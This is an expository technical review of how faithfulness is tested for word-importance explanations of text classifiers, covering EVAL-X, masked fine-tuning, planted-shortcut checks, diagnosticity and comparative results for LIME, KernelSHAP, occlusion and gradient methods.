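EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model, the evaluator, to judge the explanations. As Hsia and colleagues describe it, the evaluator learns to predict the correct label from texts with random words masked. The tester then gives the evaluator only the words that an explanation selected and measures how accurately it predicts the label.

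Some systems extract a few words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. If a developer trains both parts together, the extractor can learn a code, such as picking a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The system then predicts well, but its explanations contain no evidence. The method is meant to detect such codes by using an evaluator that trained on random fragments and so has not learned them. Its accuracy should drop on the extracted words.

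Hsia and colleagues got past this check on film reviews without looking at how the classifier reached its predictions. They took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten words and 92.4% accurate with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the check did not detect the cheat at either length.

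A high EVAL-X score therefore shows that the selected words are good evidence for the label in the data, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used them. Hase and colleagues likewise object that scores from a specialised evaluator may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. I would not use EVAL-X to test LIME or SHAP explanations of an existing classifier, although it may catch crude codes like the full stop and the comma.

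### Making the deployed model accept masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, a later paper with Madsen as first author, takes up the idea of preparing the classifier itself. It trains the classifier on both full and masked texts, so that masked texts no longer fall outside the training distribution. The procedure leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The developer also keeps a masked copy of the validation data and uses both versions to decide when to stop training.

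The researchers trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and report no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. Training took up to about twice as many epochs (passes through the data). The larger version of RoBERTa failed to train properly on two of the bAbI datasets in up to three of five runs. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell when the researchers masked every training text instead of leaving half of them intact.

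The simplest check on the result uses texts in which every token is a mask. Only the length remains, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always gives the most common label. Classifiers with masked training did, but those with ordinary training did worse.

Partly masked texts have no such reference point, so the paper uses a statistical test called MaSF:

1. Run masked validation texts through the network and record the distribution of its internal values.
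2. Mask the test texts in the order an explanation gives, and measure how extreme their internal values are against those distributions.
3. Combine the results into one p-value for each masking level. A value below 0.05 counts as a sign that the texts are out-of-distribution.

The researchers run this check for each explainer separately, because masking the top-ranked words may produce stranger texts than masking random words. Classifiers with masked training passed consistently, unlike those with ordinary training. The latter did better on BoolQ than on other datasets, perhaps because the small training set had not erased what they had learned about the mask token. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since a test can miss a real difference. The test can also raise a false alarm, as on bAbI-2, where it flagged completely masked texts that the classifier handled correctly. This probably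 happened because few validation texts had such high masking rates.

Once the classifier is ready, the removal test follows Recursive ROAR but skips the retraining. The tester masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important, explains the masked text again, masks the next 10%, and so on, comparing accuracy at each level with accuracy under random masking. Averaged over all masking levels on SST-2, accuracy was below the random-masking result by 12.2 points for a plain gradient method, 31.8 for Integrated Gradients with signed scores, 51.6 for occlusion and 56.4 for a beam search that optimised for the test.

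Occlusion scored 171% of the area that RACU treats as the maximum. A score above 100% is possible because signed scores separate the words that support a label from the words that count against it. Masking all the words that support "negative" first leaves a text that looks positive, so accuracy falls below what it would be with every word masked. For explainers with signed scores, such as LIME and SHAP, the area itself is a better summary than its share of that maximum.

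Occlusion and the search both mask words, as the test does, so their lead is partly due to the advantage any explainer has when the test alters words the same way it does. The paper also claims that masked training makes explanations more faithful, but the evidence for this is weaker. It doesn't directly compare masked training with ordinary training, because the researchers consider the test invalid on classifiers that never learned to handle masks. Instead, it makes a comparison with Recursive ROAR, where the gradient method had a RACU of 26.1% on SST-2, against 40.4% in this paper. That comparison involves different models and, in ROAR's case, leaked labels.

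They did not test LIME or SHAP. Both could in principle benefit if they mask words instead of deleting them, because their scores would then come from the kind of text the classifier had learned to handle.

### The different-model objection

Each of these remedies trains a model, so each is open to the objection that the trained model is not the one that needed explaining. Hsia and colleagues raise this objection against retraining in general. Madsen and colleagues accept it for Recursive ROAR, which they say evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model. The objection applies especially to Recursive ROAR because after the first round every explanation describes a retrained model.

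Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. This seems reasonable about what such models tend to use, but it can be wrong about an individual classifier. For example, a tester could ignore the classifier and rank every review's words with a dictionary of critical and admiring adjectives. Removing those adjectives from all the reviews would leave a new classifier little to learn from, so accuracy would drop sharply and the dictionary's ranking would pass the test, even if the original classifier relied on only two or three of those words.

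Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning handle this objection much better, because a developer can train the classifier this way before releasing it, so that the model tested is the model in use. This takes some extra training time and lowers accuracy slightly, if at all. I think this answers the objection for new classifiers. It does not help with a classifier that is already in use, and someone has to think about explanations before training begins.

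F-Fidelity, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes the model so that it adapts to altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty say this takes hours for each dataset, while their own rival test takes minutes. They also say that F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered texts, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model as deployed.

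They are right about the question, but their method still gives the deployed model texts unlike those it was trained on, even when words from other texts fill the gaps. Anyone auditing an existing classifier has to accept either unfamiliar texts or a changed model. Testing the explainer against randomly chosen words on both the original model and a copy fine-tuned on altered texts is worthwhile if possible. If the explainer beats random words on both, unfamiliar texts are a less likely reason for its success. If it does so only on the original, they are a likely reason, although the copy may also have come to rely on other words. It is sensible to check that the two models make the same predictions on full texts, but they could do so while relying on different words.

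### Working with query access only

Many people who want to test an explanation can only send texts to a classifier and read its outputs. The table shows what each remedy needs.

| Remedy | What the tester needs | Model that the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR and Recursive ROAR | The training data and many training runs | New models trained on reduced texts |
| EVAL-X | Labelled texts and one training run | The evaluator |
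| Counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning | Control over training before release | The deployed model |
| F-Fidelity | The model's weights and hours of fine-tuning | The fine-tuned copy |

Counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning and F-Fidelity all change the classifier's weights, so an outsider cannot use them. An outsider who has suitable texts can still use ROAR and EVAL-X, because both methods use models that the tester trains. An outsider could also train an evaluator on the classifier's predictions instead of the correct labels. The evaluator would learn which words predict the classifier's output, which is closer to testing whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. But a list of words typical of the predicted label would still score well, for the same reason that it does under EVAL-X.

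A user can ask the provider whether the classifier was trained on masked texts, and can partly check the answer. Only the provider can run MaSF, because it needs the network's internal values, but a test with completely masked texts needs only the classifier's outputs. If the service accepts mask tokens, the user can send masked texts of different lengths and see whether the predicted probabilities are close to the shares of the labels in the training data. If half the training reviews were positive and the classifier gives a row of masks a 0.99 probability of being negative, the user has good reason to doubt that it was trained on masked texts. The user can then mask a random 20%, 50% and 80% of the words in some labelled texts. Accuracy should fall gradually as more words are masked.

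## Checking the test on classifiers whose reasons are known

Training a classifier on masked texts makes a removal test's inputs resemble the classifier's training data, but it doesn't show which explanation of a prediction is correct. Without knowing the correct explanation, testers can't check whether the removal test gives it the best score. To create a known reason, they can plant a word that decides the label and confirm that the classifier uses it. An explainer should then rank that word first, and explanations that do so should get better removal scores than explanations that don't.

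### Planting a word

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for checking explainers in this way. Steps 1 to 5 below follow it, and step 6 extends it to the removal test.

1. Invent two tokens that never occur in the dataset, one for each label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and label the copy according to its token, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data.
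3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original data alone.
4. Run both on new texts with planted tokens. The classifier that saw the tokens in training should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Explain the planted classifier's predictions on these texts and see where the token ranks.
6. Run the removal test on those explanations and on some deliberately wrong ones, such as an explanation that ranks "dull" first.

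Step 4 is necessary because a classifier trained on texts containing the tokens may not learn to use them. High accuracy shows that the classifier applies the rule consistently, and the other classifier's failure shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label. Neither check removes any words, because if the tester confirmed the classifier's reliance on the token by deleting it, step 6 would compare the removal test with itself.

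The copies enlarged Bastings and colleagues' datasets by 20%. Classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with planted tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Planting lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the shortcuts for each dataset.

The tester needs to choose the texts for step 6 carefully. Suppose a planted classifier gives the three-word text a 0.95 probability of "negative", and adding the token for "negative" raises this to 0.99. Removing the token lowers the output by only 0.04, because "dull" and "lifeless" still support the label. If the tester adds the token for "positive" instead, the classifier might return 0.99 for "positive", and removing the token would lower that to 0.05, a fall of 0.94. An explanation that ranks the token first is correct for both texts, but it gets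 a high comprehensiveness score only on the second.

Bastings and colleagues chose the planted labels at random, so the token agrees with the review in about half of their texts. The explainers' results were very similar when they used texts in which the token always contradicts the original label. Removal scores probably depend much more on this choice, so texts with contradicting tokens are better for step 6.

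### How well explainers find planted words

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In "token in context", a token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In "ordered pair", the same two tokens always appear and their order decides the label. Real classifiers learn multi-word shortcuts too. Earlier researchers found that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of the text.

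The classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, trained on SST-2, IMDB and a dataset of toxic comments. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the explainer ranks first for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the others. The table averages precision over the three datasets, using one of the better settings for each method. "Gradient size" scores a token by how steeply the output changes with the numbers that represent the token, and "gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by those numbers.

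| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Gradient × input had perfect precision on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts, but only 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut needed a second token. A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For example, averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its size cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME was the most consistent of the four methods, although it found only about three quarters of the tokens in two-token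 shortcuts.

LIME's results also depended on how many samples it used and how it removed words. On toxic comments with a single planted token, its precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, and 3,000 samples added little. With 3,000 samples, its average precision for BERT was 0.83 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.78 when it used the mask token and 0.76 when it deleted words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because it appeared during training on the task, while the mask token did not. For the LSTM, average precision was 0.85 with either the unknown-word token or deletion.

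These results come from one training run per classifier, on English texts with two labels, and they do not include SHAP. They still show that an explainer chosen because it worked on an LSTM may fail on BERT, and that one chosen because it found a single-word shortcut may miss a two-word shortcut.

An explainer that finds only one of two planted tokens is also a good test of the removal measures. On toxic comments with the in-context shortcut, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.59, and finding both tokens required going an average of 77 places down its ranking. Comprehensiveness could miss this error, as it could with any two words that work only together, but sufficiency should detect it.

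### Planting rules in the instructions

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted rules without any training. The paper covers a recent type of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It is a single-author preprint, so its results need independent confirmation.

Each case is a routine patient note that the model would normally call non-urgent. The prompt adds a rule, such as "classify the note as 'immediate' if it mentions the code word 'velvet'". The explainer removes words from the note but not from the rule. Because the rule is in the prompt, a tester can use this method on a deployed model that accepts instructions without changing the model.

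The suite has 86 cases. Of these, 16 have one code word and 8 have the code word in capitals. Either of two words is enough in 16 cases (OR), and any of three is enough in 12. In another 16, the note must contain both of two words (AND), and in the remaining 18, the note also contains a decoy. The appendix instead lists 10 cases with capitals and 16 with decoys. Each case comes with two questions, so each model is evaluated 172 times.

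Models do not always follow such rules, so Delaunay assessed explanations only where the model had done so. The smallest of five models followed the rule in 33.7% of evaluations, and the other four in 88.4% to 96.5%. The next table shows the share of code words at the top of each explainer's ranking, for four of the models combined.

| Rule | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
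|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any of three | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One word and a decoy | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Occlusion does poorly on the OR rules, as it does with any redundant words. With three alternatives, the output falls only in copies that have lost all three code words. LIME gives such heavily cut copies little weight, which may explain its score. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty copies much more weight.

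The removal test agreed with the known answers here. For the rule with two alternatives, comprehensiveness ranked the methods in the same order as precision did, with scores of 0.72 for both versions of KernelSHAP, 0.62 for LIME and 0.46 for occlusion. With three alternatives, comprehensiveness was about 0.61 for the KernelSHAP versions and 0.44 for LIME and occlusion.

Word scores cannot show which kind of rule the model followed, since Shapley values divide the credit equally between two code words under both OR and AND. Delaunay therefore also measured interactions between pairs of words. For two words, with $v$ as the model's output and the rest of the note fixed, the interaction is

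$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over notes containing different sets of the other words. If the output is 0.02 with neither code word, 0.98 with only one and 0.99 with both, the interaction is 0.99 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.02 = −0.95. The negative sign indicates that the words are redundant. Under an AND rule, the sign is positive. The table shows how often the index recovered the planted rule, meaning both the right words and the right sign.

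| Rule | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92.0% |

Delaunay's explanation, that log-odds straighten out the flat part of the probability scale near 1, cannot be complete. If the code words' effects add up on the log-odds scale, their interaction is zero. For example, if the log-odds were −4 with neither code word, 4 with either alone and 12 with both, the interaction would be 12 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 0, even though either word is enough. Log-odds recover an OR rule only if the second code word adds less than the first on that scale too.

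Log-odds did better only on interactions under OR rules. KernelSHAP on probabilities already ranked every OR code word correctly, and probabilities did better on AND rules. The percentages also come from few evaluations. With three alternatives, 57.1% is 16 of 28 evaluations and 89.3% is 25 of 28.

Those evaluations may not be independent either, because the same case can appear with several models and both questions. A random ranking found none of the code words under the two-word OR rule but 40.5% under the three-word one, which suggests that many evaluations share the same notes or the same random order. According to the preprint, the results cover all the evaluations where these four models followed the rule. However, its counts add up to 148, while the rates at which the models followed the rules imply about 529.

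### Grading the measures

Measures of faithfulness often contradict one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a classifier's prediction for the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked best by the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, but worst by sufficiency.

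To choose between measures, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. If $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that measure $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful, then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Calculating this requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is known. Chan and colleagues paired an explanation from LIME, occlusion or one of four gradient methods with random scores, and assumed that the real method was more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a CNN (a simpler network that looks at short runs of words). The table gives the averages over the datasets and the number of classifier calls per text.

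| Measure | BERT | CNN | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with outputs as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with outputs as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

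Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which score only slightly higher than the next measure but take much less computation. The measure in the last row appears to do worse than chance because a tie counts as a failure. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so this measure usually gives both explanations the same score.

Even comprehensiveness rated random scores as more faithful than the real explanation in about a quarter of the pairs. Either the measure was wrong or the real explanation was no better than chance, and diagnosticity cannot show which. One of the gradient methods in these pairs averages the components of the gradient. When Bastings and colleagues tested that method on BERT, it ranked a single planted token about 12th on average in SST-2 sentences of around 20 tokens, roughly what chance would give. If a quarter of the real explanations were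 no more faithful than random scores, a measure could make no mistakes and still have a diagnosticity of only about 75%. Chan and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is smaller than the probability that the random scores in a pair are more faithful than the real explanation, but they can only assume that this probability is small.

A measure can also rate real explanations above random scores without testing faithfulness. For example, a measure could ignore the classifier and give a high score to any explanation that highlights critical or admiring adjectives. It would do well on film reviews, because real explainers pick out such words more often than chance does. But it would also score an explanation that highlights "dull" higher than one that highlights a planted token that actually decided the label. A tester choosing between LIME and SHAP needs a measure that can separate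 two plausible explanations, not just tell an explanation from random scores, and high diagnosticity is weak evidence that a measure can do this.

The underlying difficulty is that nobody has access to the true reasons for a prediction, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes. Chan and colleagues suggest that future work use a transparent model such as linear regression. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edited a language model's knowledge to compare a faithful explanation with a coherent but wrong one.

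One check starts with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and two altered versions of the model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is equally coherent for both versions but faithful only to the first, so a good measure of faithfulness should score it higher for that version.

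Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. All of them often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures that gave graded scores did better than those that gave only a yes or no.

These measures evaluate written explanations, not word scores, so the result doesn't contradict the figures for comprehensiveness. The test also depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by adding information to the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. If a model ignored the new information, the explanation labeled faithful would be wrong.

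The same design would work for word scores. A tester could put two invented tokens in every text and train two classifiers, each to rely on a different token. On any text where the classifiers agree, an explanation that ranks one token first is right for one classifier and wrong for the other. A removal test that couldn't distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one would have failed on an easy case. Unlike with random scores, the top word in the wrong explanation would be one that another classifier uses.

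### What a planted word leaves out

A planted token is much simpler than most of the reasons a classifier learns from ordinary data. It always predicts the label, has no synonyms and sits in one place. A classifier's reasons for calling a long review negative may be spread over dozens of words that each matter a little and depend on one another. Bastings and colleagues found that adding one more token to the shortcut made several methods perform poorly.

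Removing words can produce texts that are unfamiliar to the classifier, which can distort the result of a removal test. Deleting a planted token avoids this problem because it restores an ordinary review. A removal test can therefore give the right answer on planted tokens and still give the wrong one in normal use.

Success on a planted classifier is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explainer. If an explainer misses a token that almost completely decides the label, there is little reason to trust it on subtler evidence in the same kind of classifier. Finding the token rules out one serious failure. It makes sense to start with a single token, then plant pairs and redundant alternatives, using the same architecture, text length and removal operator as in the real test.

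## What the tests have found about SHAP and LIME on text

Testers know the right explanation when they have planted a word, but not when a classifier was trained on ordinary data. Studies of ordinary classifiers therefore compare explainers' scores with one another and with the scores of random words. Most of the evidence on LIME and SHAP comes from four studies. The two from before 2025 are dated because they tested BERT, RoBERTa and older networks. A 2025 paper by Edin and colleagues uses classifiers of the same generation. Only Delaunay's 2026 preprint tests current models. Other 2026 studies of language models, such as Basu and Chakraborty's, left out both explainers.

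### LIME and SHAP against gradient methods

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared nine explainers on three tasks: classifying e-SNLI sentence pairs, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and the sentiment of tweets averaging about 20 tokens. For each task they trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. The explainers were LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and three gradient methods in two versions each. Like KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values, but it averages sampled effects directly instead of fitting a regression.

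Their removal test masks from 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest-scored first, and records how far the classifier's F1 score (a measure of correct predictions) falls at each step. Gradient methods ranked as the most faithful. LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion were slower and, according to the paper, "considerably less faithful".

The paper's main table averages faithfulness with four other properties: agreement with words people highlighted, how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. The next table gives each method's rank among the nine by that average.

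| Task | BERT: LIME, Shapley | CNN: LIME, Shapley | LSTM: LIME, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1st, 7th | 6th, 8th | 5th, 7th |
| Film reviews | 5th, 6th | 7th, 6th | 9th, 3rd |
| Tweets | 7th, 5th | 1st, 4th | 6th, 7th |

LIME ranked above Shapley value sampling in six of the nine cases. On film reviews, LIME did worse than random scores for the LSTM, and Shapley value sampling did worse than random scores for BERT. The LSTM's F1 score on those reviews was only 0.57, so it had learned little to explain. These rankings are weak evidence about faithfulness because they come from an average in which faithfulness counts for a fifth. Another fifth is plausibility, meaning agreement with people. LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion led on predicting the classifier's confidence, as expected, since they work from changes in that confidence.

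A year later, Hase and colleagues got the opposite order. On SNLI with an ordinary BERT classifier, LIME scored 82.2 points on comprehensiveness, compared with 34.0 for Integrated Gradients and 7.1 for a plain gradient. LIME also beat Integrated Gradients on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the other four datasets where they compared the two.

The two studies tested different gradient methods, which may explain much of the conflict. Atanasova and colleagues did not include Integrated Gradients, and their best gradient methods used the size of each token's gradient. The plain gradient in the later study adds up the gradient's components, so positive and negative ones cancel. In tests with planted words, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between size and sum can by itself determine whether a gradient method works on BERT.

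Edin and colleagues ranked explainers within each of six sentiment classifiers, which were BERT and RoBERTa models trained on Yelp, IMDB or SST-2. Each model classified longer texts from all three datasets, giving 18 combinations of classifier and dataset. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients in 15 of them. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers of a network, beat LIME in all 18. The researchers also ran KernelSHAP, but their main figures show only LIME, Integrated Gradients, DecompX and attention.

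LIME should have had an advantage here, because both LIME and the test replaced words with the mask token. DecompX works from the network's internals without masked copies, so its lead can't come from masking words the way the test does. However, it requires access to the network's weights, which many LIME users don't have.

### LIME against random search

Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with methods that search for the best-scoring set of words. They tested ten BERT classifiers per dataset on 500 texts, with attention masking for both the explanations and the test. LIME used 996 classifier calls to rank the words and four to score that ranking at four lengths. Random search used about 1,000 calls for each length, one for every random set it tried.

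The table shows sufficiency in percentage points, and lower is better. "Counterfactual" means classifiers also trained on texts with most of their tokens removed.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | Random search, ordinary | LIME, counterfactual | Random search, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | 27.1 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −14.9 | −12.7 |
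| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −5.9 | −6.0 |
| SST-2 | 2.0 | −0.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

On the five datasets in the main experiment (all but SST-2), random search won nine of ten comparisons. The gap reached 21.5 points on SNLI but was always below 3 points on the four datasets of longer documents. On comprehensiveness, LIME won seven of the ten, by up to 7.5 points.

Random search scores a thousand sets of words and reports the best one, while a random baseline scores a single set chosen blindly. The search can also choose different words for each measure and each length, whereas LIME has to produce one ranking for all of them. The result therefore doesn't show that LIME is worse than choosing words at random.

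The result shows that LIME's top words are often not the best to keep. On SNLI, keeping only LIME's top words lowered the ordinary classifiers' confidence by 20 points on average, while keeping other sets of the same size did not lower it.

A likely explanation is that LIME's regression gives less weight to copies of the text that are missing more words. In this study, the comprehensiveness test removed 5 to 50% of the tokens and the sufficiency test removed 50 to 95%, so the sufficiency test evaluated LIME mainly on the kind of text that counts least in its regression.

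Text length also matters. An SNLI text averages about 24 tokens, which form only 276 pairs, so a thousand random draws of two tokens to remove will include nearly every pair. An Evidence Inference document averages 482 tokens. If a prediction depended on five particular tokens, a random set of 24 would contain all five about once in five million draws. LIME's regression estimates every word's effect from all the samples together, so LIME does not need to draw the right combination.

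The comparison with equal total budgets fits this account. When random search had 250 calls for each of the four lengths, LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all four document datasets, for both kinds of classifier. Random search still did better on SNLI and SST-2. It also did better in nine of the twelve comparisons on sufficiency, so the longer texts helped LIME much less on that measure.

A better search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps one kept word for one removed word. It usually beat LIME with the full budget of classifier calls, but with 250 calls per explanation length, LIME had higher comprehensiveness in seven of eight comparisons on documents. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest LIME for someone who cares about comprehensiveness, wants explanations at many lengths and can make only a few classifier calls.

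On very short texts, LIME's comprehensiveness score was close to the best possible. The 500 shortest SST-2 test sentences were short enough for the researchers to try every set of words. On the ordinary classifiers, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach was 56.3, and LIME reached 52.4.

### LIME against KernelSHAP on a current model

Delaunay compared LIME and KernelSHAP on Tev1-0.8B, the smallest decision model from the planted-rule tests, with 0.8 billion parameters. The test used 100 texts from e-SNLI and a set of artificial notes about emergency patients. The model answered a three-way question and a true-or-false question about each text. KernelSHAP used up to 512 altered copies of each text and ran once on probabilities and once on log-odds. The table shows the results for deleting words.

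| Task and measure | Random | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way, comprehensiveness | 0.195 | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| e-SNLI, three-way, sufficiency | 0.528 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.287 |
| e-SNLI, true-or-false, comprehensiveness | 0.156 | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.497 |
| e-SNLI, true-or-false, sufficiency | 0.343 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.220 |
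| Patient notes, three-way, comprehensiveness | 0.056 | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| Patient notes, three-way, sufficiency | 0.393 | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | −0.053 |
| Patient notes, true-or-false, comprehensiveness | 0.052 | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.445 |
| Patient notes, true-or-false, sufficiency | 0.366 | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 | −0.124 |

LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP did far better than random words in every row, and they beat occlusion on comprehensiveness each time. The preprint claims that they also beat occlusion on sufficiency, but its e-SNLI results contradict this. There, occlusion did better than LIME and log-odds KernelSHAP on both questions, and only KernelSHAP on probabilities did better than occlusion.

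LIME had higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP on probabilities in all four cases, and KernelSHAP had better sufficiency in all four. This is expected because KernelSHAP's regression gives much more weight than LIME's to copies of the text with nearly all words removed. In Zhou and Shah's earlier test, LIME also had higher comprehensiveness than SHAP, but its sufficiency was not clearly better.

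The gaps on Tev1-0.8B are small, at most 0.033 for comprehensiveness and 0.043 for sufficiency, and sampling noise could account for some of them. On ten texts with the three-way question, Delaunay compared word rankings from 512 altered copies with rankings from 1,024. The rank correlation was 0.79 for LIME and 0.84 for KernelSHAP. Doubling the number of samples still changed the rank of many words, so two explainers that differ by 0.005 could easily switch order in another run.

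Whether KernelSHAP should explain probabilities or log-odds depends mostly on the scale used in the test. Across four models, the log-odds version caused significantly larger falls in log-odds (p = 0.004), but the two versions did not differ significantly on the probability scale (p = 0.61). The choice mattered more in a test on prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disobey its instructions. A model with 9 billion parameters detected these with probabilities close to 1. The top words from the log-odds version lowered the log-odds by 0.592 on average, compared with 0.246 for the probability version, but measuring the fall in log-odds may have favored the log-odds version.

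Other results on larger models are limited. Delaunay tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 24 texts each, and KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.392 to 0.592. The results table has no random baseline or LIME scores. Without a baseline or normalisation, the range is weak evidence of which model KernelSHAP explains best.

The preprint also illustrates why plausibility cannot replace a removal test. On the three-way e-SNLI question, people had highlighted 59.1% of occlusion's top words, compared with 57.5% of LIME's and 56.5% of KernelSHAP's, yet occlusion had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

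### When a mask string replaces deletion

Delaunay repeated the comparison, replacing each removed word with the string "[MASK]", which these models had not learned to treat as a gap. Comprehensiveness on the three-way e-SNLI question changed as follows.

| Words chosen by | Deletion | Mask string |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

KernelSHAP's score fell by only 0.074, but its lead over random words shrank from 0.463 to 0.287. The random score rose because putting the string into a sentence disturbs the model whichever word it replaces. On all four combinations of task and question, every explainer's comprehensiveness fell and that of random words rose. A tester who looked only at the explainers' scores would underestimate the effect of changing the operator.

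The order of LIME and KernelSHAP also became less consistent with the mask string. Each had higher comprehensiveness in two of the four cases and better sufficiency in two. The clean split under deletion therefore depends on how words are removed as well as on the explainers' weights. Switching from whole words to the model's own subword tokens mattered less. In Delaunay's test, it changed comprehensiveness and sufficiency by at most 0.03.

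### Longer texts and texts from another domain

Edin and colleagues tested the same six classifiers on short and long Yelp reviews, with median lengths of 5 and 52 words. The table shows normalised comprehensiveness averaged over the classifiers, where 0 is the worst possible removal order and 1 is the best.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.41 |
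| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 0.37 | 0.26 |

LIME nearly matched DecompX on the short reviews but fell far behind on the long ones. DecompX did equally well on both, so the long reviews are not the obstacle in themselves. LIME has many more words to rank in a long review, and its estimates get noisier unless the number of samples grows too. This is consistent with LIME beating random search on long documents, since the extra words hurt random search even more.

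Scores varied widely between the classifiers included in these averages. On the long reviews, LIME's normalised score was 0.56 for one BERT model and 0.16 for the RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. Each method in the figure had its lowest or nearly its lowest score on that RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the model combines words in ways that don't fit these methods' assumptions, but they have not examined its internals to check.

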